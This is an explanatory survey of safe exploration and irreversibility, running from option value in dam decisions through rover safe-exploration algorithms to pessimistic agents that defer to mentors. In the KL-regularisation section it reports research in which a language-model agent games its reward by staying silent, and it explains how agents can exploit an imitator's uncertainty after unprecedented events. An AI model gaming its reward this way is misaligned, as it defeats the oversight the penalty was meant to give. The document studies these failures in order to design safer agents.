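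The exploration bonus on a slot machine arm and the option value of an undammed valley both reflect the value of information. A gambler gets that information by pulling the arm, and a government gets it by waiting while the valley is surveyed. The information an action produces is a reason to take it only if the agent can still use it afterwards. The gambler can, because every arm is still available after a pull. A government that dams the valley to see what happens learns the result too late to choose differently, and one that waits without a survey keeps the choice but learns nothing.

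Which kind of learning applies is an empirical question. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where drilling exploratory wells may be the way to learn whether there are commercial quantities. They think such cases are less typical of conservation disputes, where the main uncertainty is about environmental costs or the benefits of preservation. Biologists find out whether a plant has medicinal uses by studying it, which doesn't require flooding its habitat.

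### Small trials

If a project is divisible, the government can develop part of the land to learn about the rest. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, reveals the truth. Suppose the valley's payoffs divide in proportion to area, and the government develops a share *d* in the first period. The developed share pays 20*d* over both periods, and the rest is worth 24(1 − *d*), the same rate as with the survey, so the total is 24 − 4*d*. A trial on 1% of the land is worth 23.96, much better than either developing everything or leaving everything alone. Active information therefore favors some irreversible development, but it can also favor not developing everything at once.

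Larger projects usually reveal more. Attanasi and Montesano use the example of a holiday village in an unspoilt landscape: the more the developers build, the sooner they learn how many tourists will come and how much the local people mind. In their model, the probability of learning the truth in time rises in proportion to the developed share. If developing the whole valley would reveal the truth for certain and waiting reveals nothing, a trial on a share *d* is worth

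18 + 8*d* − 6*d*².

This is highest, at about 20.7, when *d* = 2/3, so the government should develop two thirds and preserve one third. This trial is much larger than Freeman's because the government would probably learn nothing from a small one. Even the best trial is only 0.7 better than full development.

Their model also allows both kinds of information at once. In the next table, a survey may succeed even if the government develops nothing, and development raises the chance of learning the truth in proportion to the share developed, reaching certainty at full development.

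| Chance that the survey succeeds | Share preserved, survey only | Value | Share preserved, survey and trials | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20 | 33% | 20.7 |
| 25% | 0% | 20 | 44% | 20.9 |
| 50% | 100% | 21 | 67% | 21.3 |
| 100% | 100% | 24 | 100% | 24 |

The possibility of learning from development can thus save land. If the survey has a 25% chance of success, a government that ignored trials would develop the whole valley, while one that used them would preserve 44% of it. The government that uses trials holds some land back because what it learns from the developed part is useful only if there is still land to decide about. If the chance is 50%, the possibility of learning leads to more development, and a government that would otherwise have left the whole valley alone develops a third of it.

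These figures are based on the assumption that a third of the project yields a third of the benefit. That may be roughly true of a holiday village or a forest that loggers clear in strips, but a third of a dam holds back no water. A trial on a small tributary might avoid this problem, but it might reveal little about the effects of flooding the main valley.

### Caution beyond expected value

Suppose there is no survey and no useful trial. The government should build the dam if it goes by expected value, since building yields 20 and preserving the valley in both periods yields 17 on average. It would need a further argument to defend preservation. Most economists who study such problems use subjective expected utility, in which a planner averages over its own probabilities. *The Treatment of Uncertainty and Learning* calls this by far the dominant framework in economics. The framework allows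 risk aversion, since a planner can value each extra unit of reward less than the one before, but it requires the planner to assign probabilities.

A risk-averse planner accepts a lower average reward in return for a more certain one, whether or not the more certain option is reversible. In this example, the dam yields 20 for certain, while the preserved valley yields either 38 or 8, so risk aversion strengthens the case for the dam. It would favour preservation if the dam were the riskier option, for example because it might fill with silt or fail in an earthquake.

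The government might instead distrust its own probabilities. The figure of 0.3 may be little more than a guess, and any figure above 0.4 would make the valley worth preserving even without a survey. If the government refuses to rely on any figure, it could use minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best choice. Building loses 18 if the valley turns out to be valuable, and preserving it loses 12 if it doesn't, so the rule favours preservation. Distrust of a rough estimate is a reason to give it less weight, but this rule ignores even good estimates. It would still favour preservation if botanists had excellent evidence that the chance of a valuable plant was one in a million.

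The third argument is precaution. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) trace the Precautionary Principle to international agreements from the mid-1980s onwards. In the Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse delay in preventing serious and irreversible damage. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a version under which governments should pay a premium to keep things as they are while they learn more. With a survey on the way, expected value alone justifies paying that premium. The government gives up 2 in the first period by not building, and it would be right to give up as much as 6.

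A stronger form of caution would preserve the valley even if the premium were higher or no information were coming. It requires treating an irreversible loss as worse than its expected size indicates, which in turn requires deciding which losses count as irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, objects that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs in one direction and any loss is in a sense irreversible. A government that leaves the valley alone never gets back the electricity it could have generated in the first period. Most people would regard that as a lesser loss than a drowned valley, but since both losses are permanent, they would have to defend the judgement by the size of the losses and whether anything could replace what was lost.

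## A rover on unknown ground: optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

A rover on Mars can face an irreversible decision at almost every step, because it may roll down a slope that it can't climb back up. Radio signals take many minutes to arrive from Earth, so the rover has to judge some of these steps by itself. A rover that assumes the best about unknown ground will eventually get stuck, but one that assumes the worst will never leave the landing site. One solution is to make the rover optimistic about what it might find but pessimistic about whether it can get there and back.

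### Going only where the way back is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare safe exploration to skiing, where a careful skier avoids a valley with no lift. They call a policy safe at level δ if the agent, when recalled at a random moment, would get home with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance and the agent's ignorance of the terrain. Suppose the agent comes to two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and can't tell them apart. A way home certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of taking it.

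An agent that plans with an average of the possible worlds can miss such dangers. Suppose a door on the way home either always opens or never does, with even odds. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying is sure to get through eventually. Its actual chance of getting through is only 50%, however often it tries.

Deciding whether any policy reaches a given safety level is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by constructing a route home with many stages, each with three passages. Whether a passage is open depends on a yes-or-no fact about the world, and the same fact can open a passage at one stage and close one at another. The agent has a chance of getting home only if some combination of facts leaves a passage open at every stage. Determining whether such a combination exists is 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem.

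They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain transition, so any policy that meets it also meets the original condition. Some safe policies fail the stricter condition, which overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two in one grid example. Among the policies that pass, the agent follows the one with the largest total of reward and exploration bonuses, much as R-MAX would.

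Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb slopes of only up to 5°, which made many descents irreversible. They measured how much each rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
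| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious rover in the table learned more than twice as much. A rover required to have a 100% chance of getting back could not explore at all. The rover with the highest figure was allowed up to a 30% chance of never getting back, a risk few operators would accept with a real rover.

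### A corridor of five cells

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) developed SafeMDP, an algorithm that evaluates each cell of the terrain separately. The rover enters a cell only if the lower bound on the cell's safety passes a threshold and the algorithm has identified a safe route there and back.

Suppose a rover can handle slopes of up to 25° and stands in the first of five cells in a row. It knows that this cell is safe and that neighbouring cells differ in slope by at most 8°. It can measure only the cell it is in. One measurement is accurate to within 3°, and four together to within 1.5°. The first four cells have slopes of 5°, 11°, 15° and 19°. For simplicity, each measured range is centred on the true slope.

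| Cell | Measurements | Plausible slope | Steepest possible next cell | Same, if this cell is as flat as plausible | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2° to 8° | 16° | 10° | Enter cell 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 8° to 14° | 22° | 16° | Enter cell 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 12° to 18° | 26° | 20° | Measure again |
| 3 | 4 | 13.5° to 16.5° | 24.5° | 21.5° | Enter cell 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 16° to 22° | 30° | 24° | Measure again |
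| 4 | 4 | 17.5° to 20.5° | 28.5° | 25.5° | Stop |

The rover moves to the next cell only when the steepest slope that cell could have is within the rover's limit. After one measurement in cell 3, the slope in cell 4 could still be as steep as 26°, so the rover stays where it is. Three more measurements lower this upper bound to 24.5°, and cell 4 joins the safe set.

The second-to-last column shows the optimistic part of SafeMDP, which takes measurements where a favourable result could show that new ground is safe. In cell 4, this is still possible after one measurement but not after four, so the rover stops measuring and never enters cell 5. If cell 5 has a slope of 22°, the rover could have crossed it but never finds that out.

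Even if a cell passes the slope test, the rover avoids it unless it has identified a safe route back. Suppose cell 4 is flat but lies below a ledge that the rover can roll down but not climb. The rover then stays out of cell 4 unless it has identified another safe way to return.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe cell and eventually explores everything it could show to be safe from its starting point, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof requires that the rover start somewhere safe and that safety vary smoothly from place to place. In the symmetric trap, the agent has no safe first action, so the method can't begin. In the corridor, the rover relies on the slope changing by at most 8° between neighbouring cells. If cell 4 were a crevasse with a slope of 28°, the rover would calculate a maximum of 24.5° and drive into it.

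Another test of SafeMDP used a simulated rover on Martian terrain, in an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill too steep to climb and a crater too steep to leave. In 525 rounds of measurement, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. Without the check for a way back, it soon got stuck. Without the slope limit, it crossed the edge of the crater and tried an unsafe move. Without the optimistic choice of where to measure, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

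The proof does not cover this test's settings. The rover used a safety margin of about 1.4 standard deviations, but for an accepted risk of 5%, the proof's formula gives a margin of at least several hundred after 525 measurements. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the assumed smoothness to get both safety and useful exploration.

### A reward to maximise and a budget for harm

SafeMDP only maps the terrain, while *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also gives the rover a reward to collect, on a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain with a slope limit of 25°. Many later methods use a constrained MDP, in which every step has a reward and a separate cost. The agent looks for the policy that earns the highest expected reward while keeping its expected total cost within a set limit.

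An agent that combines the two attitudes uses the upper bound for reward and the lower bound for safety, or the highest plausible cost. Suppose it has a cost budget of 10 and can choose from three routes.

| Route | Plausible reward | Plausible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar plain | 50 to 55 | 2 to 4 |
| Ridge | 40 to 90 | 3 to 9 |
| Crater rim | 60 to 120 | 5 to 30 |

An agent that is optimistic about both reward and safety takes the crater rim, and one that is pessimistic about both stays on the plain. The mixed agent rules out the crater rim because its cost could be 30, then takes the ridge because it could yield 90. If the ridge yields only 40, the agent loses at most 15 points on that trip and can return to the plain next time.

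A budget for expected cost still allows some disasters. If a cost of 1 stands for the loss of the robot, a budget of 0.05 per episode lets the agent lose one robot in every twenty episodes on average.

Optimism about reward may also fail to make the safe set grow, because the measurements that would show a better policy to be safe may have to come from places that offer no reward. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) therefore has its agent ignore reward for a fixed number of episodes. During this phase, the agent considers only policies that stay within the budget in every plausible model, and follows the one that should take it where its model is most uncertain. It starts to pursue reward after this phase ends.

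In simulations of swinging up a pendulum or a pole on a cart, ActSafe did nothing unsafe during ten episodes of exploration. A version without pessimism did behave unsafely, but ended up with a higher reward. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues first let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour, because an untrained neural network cannot yet predict what is dangerous. These steps made up less than 5% of all the data, but a physical robot would need somewhere harmless to take them. Afterwards, ActSafe exceeded the limit on unsafe behaviour much less than the methods they compared it with.

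*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) instead starts with a cautious policy, perhaps from a simulator or old data, that is safe but performs poorly. Before each step, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the step and then following the cautious policy. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the step. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. Ignoring discounting, an agent with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4 can take a step estimated at 5 but not one estimated at 7.

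Between episodes, SOOPER plans in a learned model with a bonus for uncertainty. In this model, an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would still earn. The agent therefore learns to look for safe routes that earn more than the cautious policy. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER meets the cost limit in every episode while its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. ActSafe's guarantee also covers safety during learning, but gives little information about how much reward the agent misses while exploring.

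SOOPER stayed within the safety limit in all five simulated tasks in which Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy with slightly wrong physics. They also let it learn on a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within the limit throughout and ended up with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. But the car was reset after each episode, whereas a rover on Mars would have to learn in a single run without resets, which Wendl and colleagues list as an open problem.

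### Learning what can be undone

SafeMDP is given where every move leads, so it can compute which moves are reversible. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) estimate reversibility from experience. They show a neural network two observations from the same run in random order and train it to predict which came first. Its predictions become confident for an intact vase and its fragments, because the intact vase always comes first, but stay uncertain for an open and a closed door, which can come in either order. The agent treats a step as irreversible if the network is confident enough that the resulting situation never comes before the starting one.

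Grinsztajn and colleagues use this estimate either to penalise irreversible actions or to block them. In a small simulated garden, where stepping on the grass spoils it permanently, an agent with the blocking rule learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, random actions with the blocking rule did far better than two standard learning algorithms, whose best runs lasted 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In both tests, however, the network had been trained on data from an agent that acted at random, and the garden result doesn't count any grass that agent spoiled.

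The blocking rule needs a threshold, and the right one depends on the environment. In the garden, too low a threshold let the agent spoil some grass, and one above 0.4 kept it from reaching the goal. Grinsztajn and colleagues also tested random walkers on a grid beside a cliff, with wind that sometimes pushed them towards the edge. The table shows the average number of steps survived, up to a maximum of 250.

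| Chance of a push per step | No blocking | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 20% | 19 | 27 | 29 | 86 | 239 |
| 40% | 10 | 13 | 25 | 152 | 250 |

Any of these thresholds kept the walkers alive when there was no wind, but the lowest one was almost useless in strong wind. A step towards the edge often looks reversible because many walkers get back, but the wind pushes others over.

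The estimate can also be wrong because of how the records were produced. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that an action's reversibility score is at least half the true chance of getting back, given how the recorded agent behaves. A very low score therefore means that the action is hard to undo, but a high score doesn't guarantee that it is easy. Suppose nearly all recorded robots start at the foot of a slope, one in ten reaches the top, and hardly any drive down again. In records with both places, the foot almost always comes before the top. The network would therefore give driving down a high reversibility score, although nine out of ten robots would not get back up.

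The network can also make the opposite error. If an agent always visits the kitchen before the hall, the network may wrongly predict that the agent can't go from the hall to the kitchen. Grinsztajn and colleagues try to limit such errors by using agents that keep changing their behaviour and act partly at random.

### An undo button

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) adds a way to reverse a step. The agent scores each action by how often it returns to a state within *K* steps of taking that action, and it is penalized for actions with low scores. The program also puts the agent back where it was if the result of a step falls far enough below what the agent predicted.

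In a standard grid game where the agent walks beside a cliff, the full method reduced the average number of falls per episode from 2.209 to 0.0037 over 100,000 episodes. Nearly all of this reduction came from the undo operation, which did just as well without the reversibility score. An agent with only the score averaged 2.378 falls per episode, more than an agent with neither.

The score worked best with *K* = 2. With longer horizons, risky detours along the cliff edge counted as reversible. In this game, a fall puts the agent back at the start, so an agent that falls near the start can return to where it was in a few steps. The score measures the return but not the 100 points lost in the fall.

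The number of falls also needs careful interpretation. Each ordinary step loses 1 point, and the reported average loss of 179.8 points matches 182.9 steps minus the 3.4 that the program undid, plus the few remaining falls. The penalties for undone falls therefore seem to be missing from the results. This makes sense in a simulator, which can restore an earlier state exactly. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that a real system may be unable to do this, and a rover that has fallen into a crater cannot undo the fall.

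### Why traps make learning and planning hard

These methods work because the agent can learn something about a dangerous action without taking it, which is not guaranteed in general. Researchers call a prior learnable if some algorithm's expected regret, as a share of the attainable reward, shrinks to zero as the agent plans further ahead. A prior with traps is usually not learnable. In the symmetric trap with even odds, every algorithm loses half the attainable reward on average, no matter how far ahead the agent plans. The same problem arises whenever there is a fixed chance that the agent must make a lasting choice before it can get the relevant evidence.

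Some priors with traps are still learnable. Suppose the agent in the symmetric trap can use one step to read a sign showing which action is good. It then avoids the trap and loses only one step's reward, a share of the total that goes to zero as the future gets longer. But Kosoy points out that even checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard.

If a prior isn't learnable, Bayesian expected value can still guide the agent, but finding the exact best plan is also NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses. A puzzle shows why. An agent passes a row of switches and sets each one to on or off. Each hypothesis lists three settings, such as "switch 1 on, switch 4 off, switch 7 on". As soon as the agent makes a setting that the true hypothesis lists, it moves to a state with a reward of 1 forever. If it passes the last switch without a match, it gets 0 forever.

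If all the hypotheses are equally likely, the agent's chance of success is the share of hypotheses that its settings satisfy. The best plan is therefore certain to succeed only if some combination of settings satisfies every hypothesis. Checking whether one exists is again the 3SAT problem, even though the puzzle has only two more states than switches.

### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy suggests looking for priors that include traps but that an agent can still learn safely, and that a computer can recognise efficiently. One proposal, the "expanding safety envelope", resembles SafeMDP but relies on a list of hypotheses instead of the assumption that terrain is smooth. Each hypothesis marks some actions as safe, meaning that they don't reduce what the agent can achieve in the long run. In every state, at least one of the best actions must be marked as safe.

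The agent chooses at random among the actions that are safe under every hypothesis it still considers possible. It observes what these actions do and rules out the hypotheses that don't fit. More actions may then be safe under all the remaining hypotheses, and the agent repeats the process with the larger set. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and action A is safe under both, B is a trap only under the first, and C is a trap only under the second. The agent begins with A. If A turns on a red lamp under the first hypothesis and a green one under the second, the agent soon knows which of B and C it can take. If the lamp is red under both, the set of safe actions never grows, and the agent needs outside information, for example from a mentor.

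Given a list of hypotheses with marked actions, a computer can efficiently check whether this process will find enough safe actions for an optimal policy. If it won't, the designer might look for the most probable part of the list for which the process would succeed. Kosoy speculated that finding the best such part may be too hard, but that an efficient algorithm could get as close to it as possible, and that this might be connected to the Unique Games Conjecture. That conjecture implies that even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard for many optimisation problems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture's link to safe exploration is still speculative.

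The envelope suggests a more general rule that an agent should be optimistic when it would lose little by resolving its uncertainty and pessimistic when it could lose a lot. In cell 4 of the corridor, the rover loses little by taking another measurement, so it can act on the hope of a good result. Entering cell 5 to find out how steep it is could destroy the rover, so it should assume the worst there.

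Kosoy would apply the same rule to mistakes that are slow to repair. When a regret bound depends on the diameter, the mistake that takes longest to repair determines the guarantee. A robot could instead treat a room that is very hard to leave as a trap until it knows more. Kosoy expects this approach to give better bounds, but proposed it as a research direction without proving any.

The rule only approximates Bayesian planning, and can do so poorly. In the final version of the 100-step example, the agent can resolve its uncertainty only by permanently giving up the known action, so under the rule it is pessimistic and accepts 50 points. But if the good world has a 90% probability, the untried action is worth 90 points on average.

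## A pessimistic agent that can defer to a mentor

A rover can explore safely if its designers know something about the danger, such as how much the slope can change from one cell to the next. In a more complicated world, designers may not be able to list the disasters they fear, or say which actions would cause them. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an idealised agent for this situation. The agent avoids novelty and, as with Mentee, a mentor does the exploring.

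A strict pessimist that considered every computable environment would rule out every action, so Cohen and Hutter let the agent ignore the least probable environments. They adapted the design from Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, replacing the best case with the worst case.

### Ignoring the least likely worlds

The agent starts with a list of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from the history and the chosen action. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At every step, it ranks the models by probability and collects them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a fixed fraction β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value under any of the collected models is highest. That lowest value is the agent's pessimistic value.

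Suppose there are four models, and the agent can choose between an untried action and a familiar one.

| Model | Probability | Value of untried action | Value of familiar action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.8, the first two models are enough, since their probabilities add up to 0.9. The untried action is worth 0.9 under both, so the agent takes it. With β = 0.95, the agent has to include the third model, under which the untried action is worth only 0.1, so it keeps to the familiar action. A Bayesian would take the untried action, which has an expected value of 0.82.

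The more cautious agent can change its mind without trying the action. If it observes something three times as likely under the first two models as under the others, the combined probability of the first two rises from 90% to about 96%. That exceeds β without the other models, so the agent takes the untried action.

The rule also depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. Suppose ten models share the 90%, with 9% each, and one model in which the untried action is bad has the other 10%. That model now ranks first, so the agent avoids the action whatever β is.

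### When the mentor takes over

Without a mentor, the agent with β = 0.95 might never find out what the untried action does. It therefore also keeps a list of models of the mentor's policy, which it updates whenever it sees the mentor act. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their probabilities, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value plus random positive noise, the mentor chooses the next action. The draw is a form of Thompson sampling, but it affects only whether the agent defers, so an unlucky draw cannot make the agent try something dangerous on its own.

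In the example, the cautious agent's pessimistic value is 0.5. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the untried action, and the noise is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. There is a 90% chance that the agent draws a world in which the untried action is worth 0.9, and a 20% chance that the noise is below 0.4, the difference between 0.9 and 0.5, so the agent defers with probability 18%. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the mentor would take the action, the probability of deferring falls to 9%. The agent with β = 0.8 never defers here, because its pessimistic value is already 0.9.

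The agent also defers whenever its pessimistic value is zero, meaning that every policy could turn out to be worthless. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum, so the agent never receives a reward of zero, though it considers one possible. With probability 1, it defers for this reason only finitely many times.

### Matching the mentor while asking less

Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent's lists include the true world and the mentor's true policy, then in the limit the agent's value is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. Roughly, if the mentor kept an advantage, the agent would keep deferring and so keep learning what the mentor's actions lead to. The models in its top set would come to predict the same results for those actions, and the agent could then do as well as the mentor without deferring.

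Neither result gives a time scale. Both compare values from the agent's present situation, so, like asymptotic optimality, they don't rule out the agent falling into a trap first.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The mentor averages 0.75 per step. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time for any β, so it averages more than the mentor and is not just imitating it.

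### Why the agent does not set precedents

The third result concerns events that have never happened before. For a given event, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it goes to zero as β approaches 1. Either the mentor causes it first, or it probably never happens. The proof uses an imaginary world that we can call the shadow world:

1. The shadow world is identical to the true world until the event happens. From then on, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
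2. Until the event happens, both worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence changes their relative probability. If the shadow world starts out a thousandth as probable as the true one, it stays that way.
3. Unlucky observations can lower the probability of the true world, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/*k* of its starting value is at most 1/*k*.
4. If β is greater than 1 minus the shadow world's probability, the top set has to include the shadow world, because all the other models together do not exceed β.
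5. Any policy that causes the event on the next step then has a lowest value of 0. The agent chooses a policy with a higher lowest value or, if there is none, defers to the mentor.

The probability that the agent never causes the event first is therefore at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* · *w*),

where *w* is the starting probability of the true world and *c* is the probability of the shadow world relative to it. Suppose *w* is 1% and *c* is one in a thousand. For a 99% guarantee, β has to be at least 0.9999999, and with β = 0.95 the formula guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first. If this raises the probability of the true world to 50%, a β of 0.999995 is enough.

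The shadow world resembles the hell in a dogmatic prior, but it can deter the agent with a probability below 99%. Under maximin, it only has to be probable enough to enter the top set.

The argument works only if the agent's list contains the shadow world, so a short list of models chosen by hand may give no protection. Cohen and Hutter use a list of every world that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. If a program can also check for the event within slightly tighter limits, a program for the shadow world fits within the original limits, so the list contains that world.

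Designers therefore don't have to define the event or even think of it in advance, and the mentor doesn't have to recognise it. For example, a mentor could be very unlikely to happen to take a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor couldn't see that it was dangerous.

### What a precedent covers

The proof applies equally to good and bad events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent also avoids harmless new events. Some of these, such as reaching the millionth step, are unavoidable. If β is high enough to cover that event, every action on that step has a pessimistic value of 0, and the agent has to ask the mentor for no good reason.

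Once the mentor has caused an event, the agent is no longer protected from it. The event's shadow world predicted a reward of 0 from then on, so the next positive reward rules that world out. Suppose a mentor drives through a red light once to let an ambulance pass. Driving through a red light now has a precedent, although doing so without an ambulance behind does not. This narrower event takes longer to describe, so its shadow world is likely to start with a lower probability, and the agent may need a higher β to be protected from the event.

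A less obvious weakness is that a mentor who would be safe when acting alone may still cause an unwanted event from a situation that the agent has created. In the coin example, suppose the event is that an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices favour heads. A mentor who tosses a fair coin would probably never cause this event, but with this agent it is certain to happen. By the theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not make the final choice that convinces the observer, so the mentor must make it. The agent chooses heads so often that one more toss by the mentor is enough to convince the observer.

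### How much pessimism is too much

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes an earlier and more extreme form of pessimism. Heger's 1994 learning algorithm evaluates each action by the worst total reward that could follow it, however unlikely. In Heger's example, one policy averages about 311 points but may earn only 44, while another always earns about 310. The algorithm chooses the second, and giving up about one point on average seems reasonable to avoid the bad result.

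But the algorithm never raises an estimate, so one unlucky result counts against an action permanently. Gaskett tested it in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff and random movements, and found it extremely pessimistic. According to Cohen and Hutter's summary, this extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Their own agent is less extreme because it averages over chance within each model, takes the worst case only across models, and leaves out the least probable models. Gaskett's result therefore doesn't apply to it directly. But the theorem on unprecedented events requires β to approach 1, which brings the agent closer to strict worst-case planning.

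Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent could still be useful. It should act on a pattern in its observations if a reasonable observer would be more than β confident that the pattern is real. People probably miss many patterns that are 99% likely to be real, so an agent with β = 0.99 might do considerably better than a human mentor. Far fewer patterns would meet the threshold at β = 0.9999999. In a forum post of the same title, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting and would almost certainly be less likely to exceed human performance. It is unclear how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism.

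The agent also can't run in practice with a realistic list of models, because updating the probabilities of so many programs takes too much computation. If the true world is missing from the list, none of the three results applies.

### Staying close to an imitator

An agent might get similar protection more easily by staying close to what the mentor would do. Developers have often trained language models this way, rewarding good answers but penalising departures from a base model that imitates human writing. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the agent's choices give, on average, that they came from the agent rather than the imitator. If the agent always does something that the imitator would do with probability *q*, the divergence is ln(1/*q*) nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore permits behaviour that the imitator would show about once in 22,000 cases.

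Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection can fail even if the mentor is perfectly safe, because the imitator is uncertain about the mentor. For every model of the mentor, there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then pursues reward by any means, so the mentor's behavior before the event can't distinguish the two. If the rule for switching takes 20 bits to describe, the imitator gives such models about a millionth of its total weight. An agent that follows the rule after the event then has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues. More data on the mentor hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

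This construction is the counterpart of the shadow world. A reward-seeking agent can go ahead even if there is only a small probability that the mentor would approve, whereas a small probability of hell is enough to stop a maximin agent.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model then close to the state of the art. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The agent used most of the budget in the first few turns, after which continued silence was likely under the base model. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above this agent's in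 89% of cases.

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent was also often silent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who is trying to talk. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats away from the people the imitator copied. The experiment shows that an agent can exploit an imitator's uncertainty about simple behaviour. It does not test the further claim that the highest-reward policies are usually simple.

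Pessimism can repair the imitator too. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) takes the most probable models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks the mentor with the probability left over, which is larger when the models disagree more. Suppose the mentor goes left with probability 80% and right with 20% under one model, and left with 60% and right with 40% under another. The imitator then goes left with probability 60%, goes right with 20%, and asks the mentor with the remaining 20%.

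In a toy test, this imitator recommended restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million models of the human adviser. Clients left if they had strong evidence that someone had misjudged their tastes. Each run lasted 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which involved a request. The imitator asked the adviser 487 times per run on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

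As long as the true mentor is among the collected models, the probability the imitator assigns to an action is never higher than the mentor's. Staying within a given budget of the imitator is therefore at least as strict as staying within the same budget of the mentor, and it rules out any action the mentor would never take. But there may be no action that fits the budget, and then the agent has to ask for help. The designer also has to choose how many models to collect without knowing how probable the true one is. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such an imitator for language models.

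### Putting the pessimism into the rewards

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a simpler way to make an agent pessimistic. The agent chooses actions by ordinary Bayesian expected value over all computable environments. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −*L* possible, where *L* is a large number. Once it has received good rewards for a long time, trying something new could gain it little but lose it a great deal.

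The agent defers to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or less. Suppose *L* is 1,000 and every available policy has at least a 0.2% chance of leading to a reward of −1,000 forever. The agent's expected value is then at most −1, so a mentor takes over. The agent also defers at random times, less and less often, to learn from what its mentors do.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if *L* is large enough for a given event, their agent never causes that event before a mentor does. This guarantee holds with certainty, whereas the 2020 agent's is only probable, and it doesn't depend on how probable the true environment was at the start. They also prove a regret bound relative to the best mentor.

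A larger *L* can extend protection beyond the first precedent. If *L* is 100 times the minimum for a given event, the mentors have to cause the event at least nine times before the agent can cause it by its own choice. In the red-light example, a single exception by the mentor would no longer be enough.

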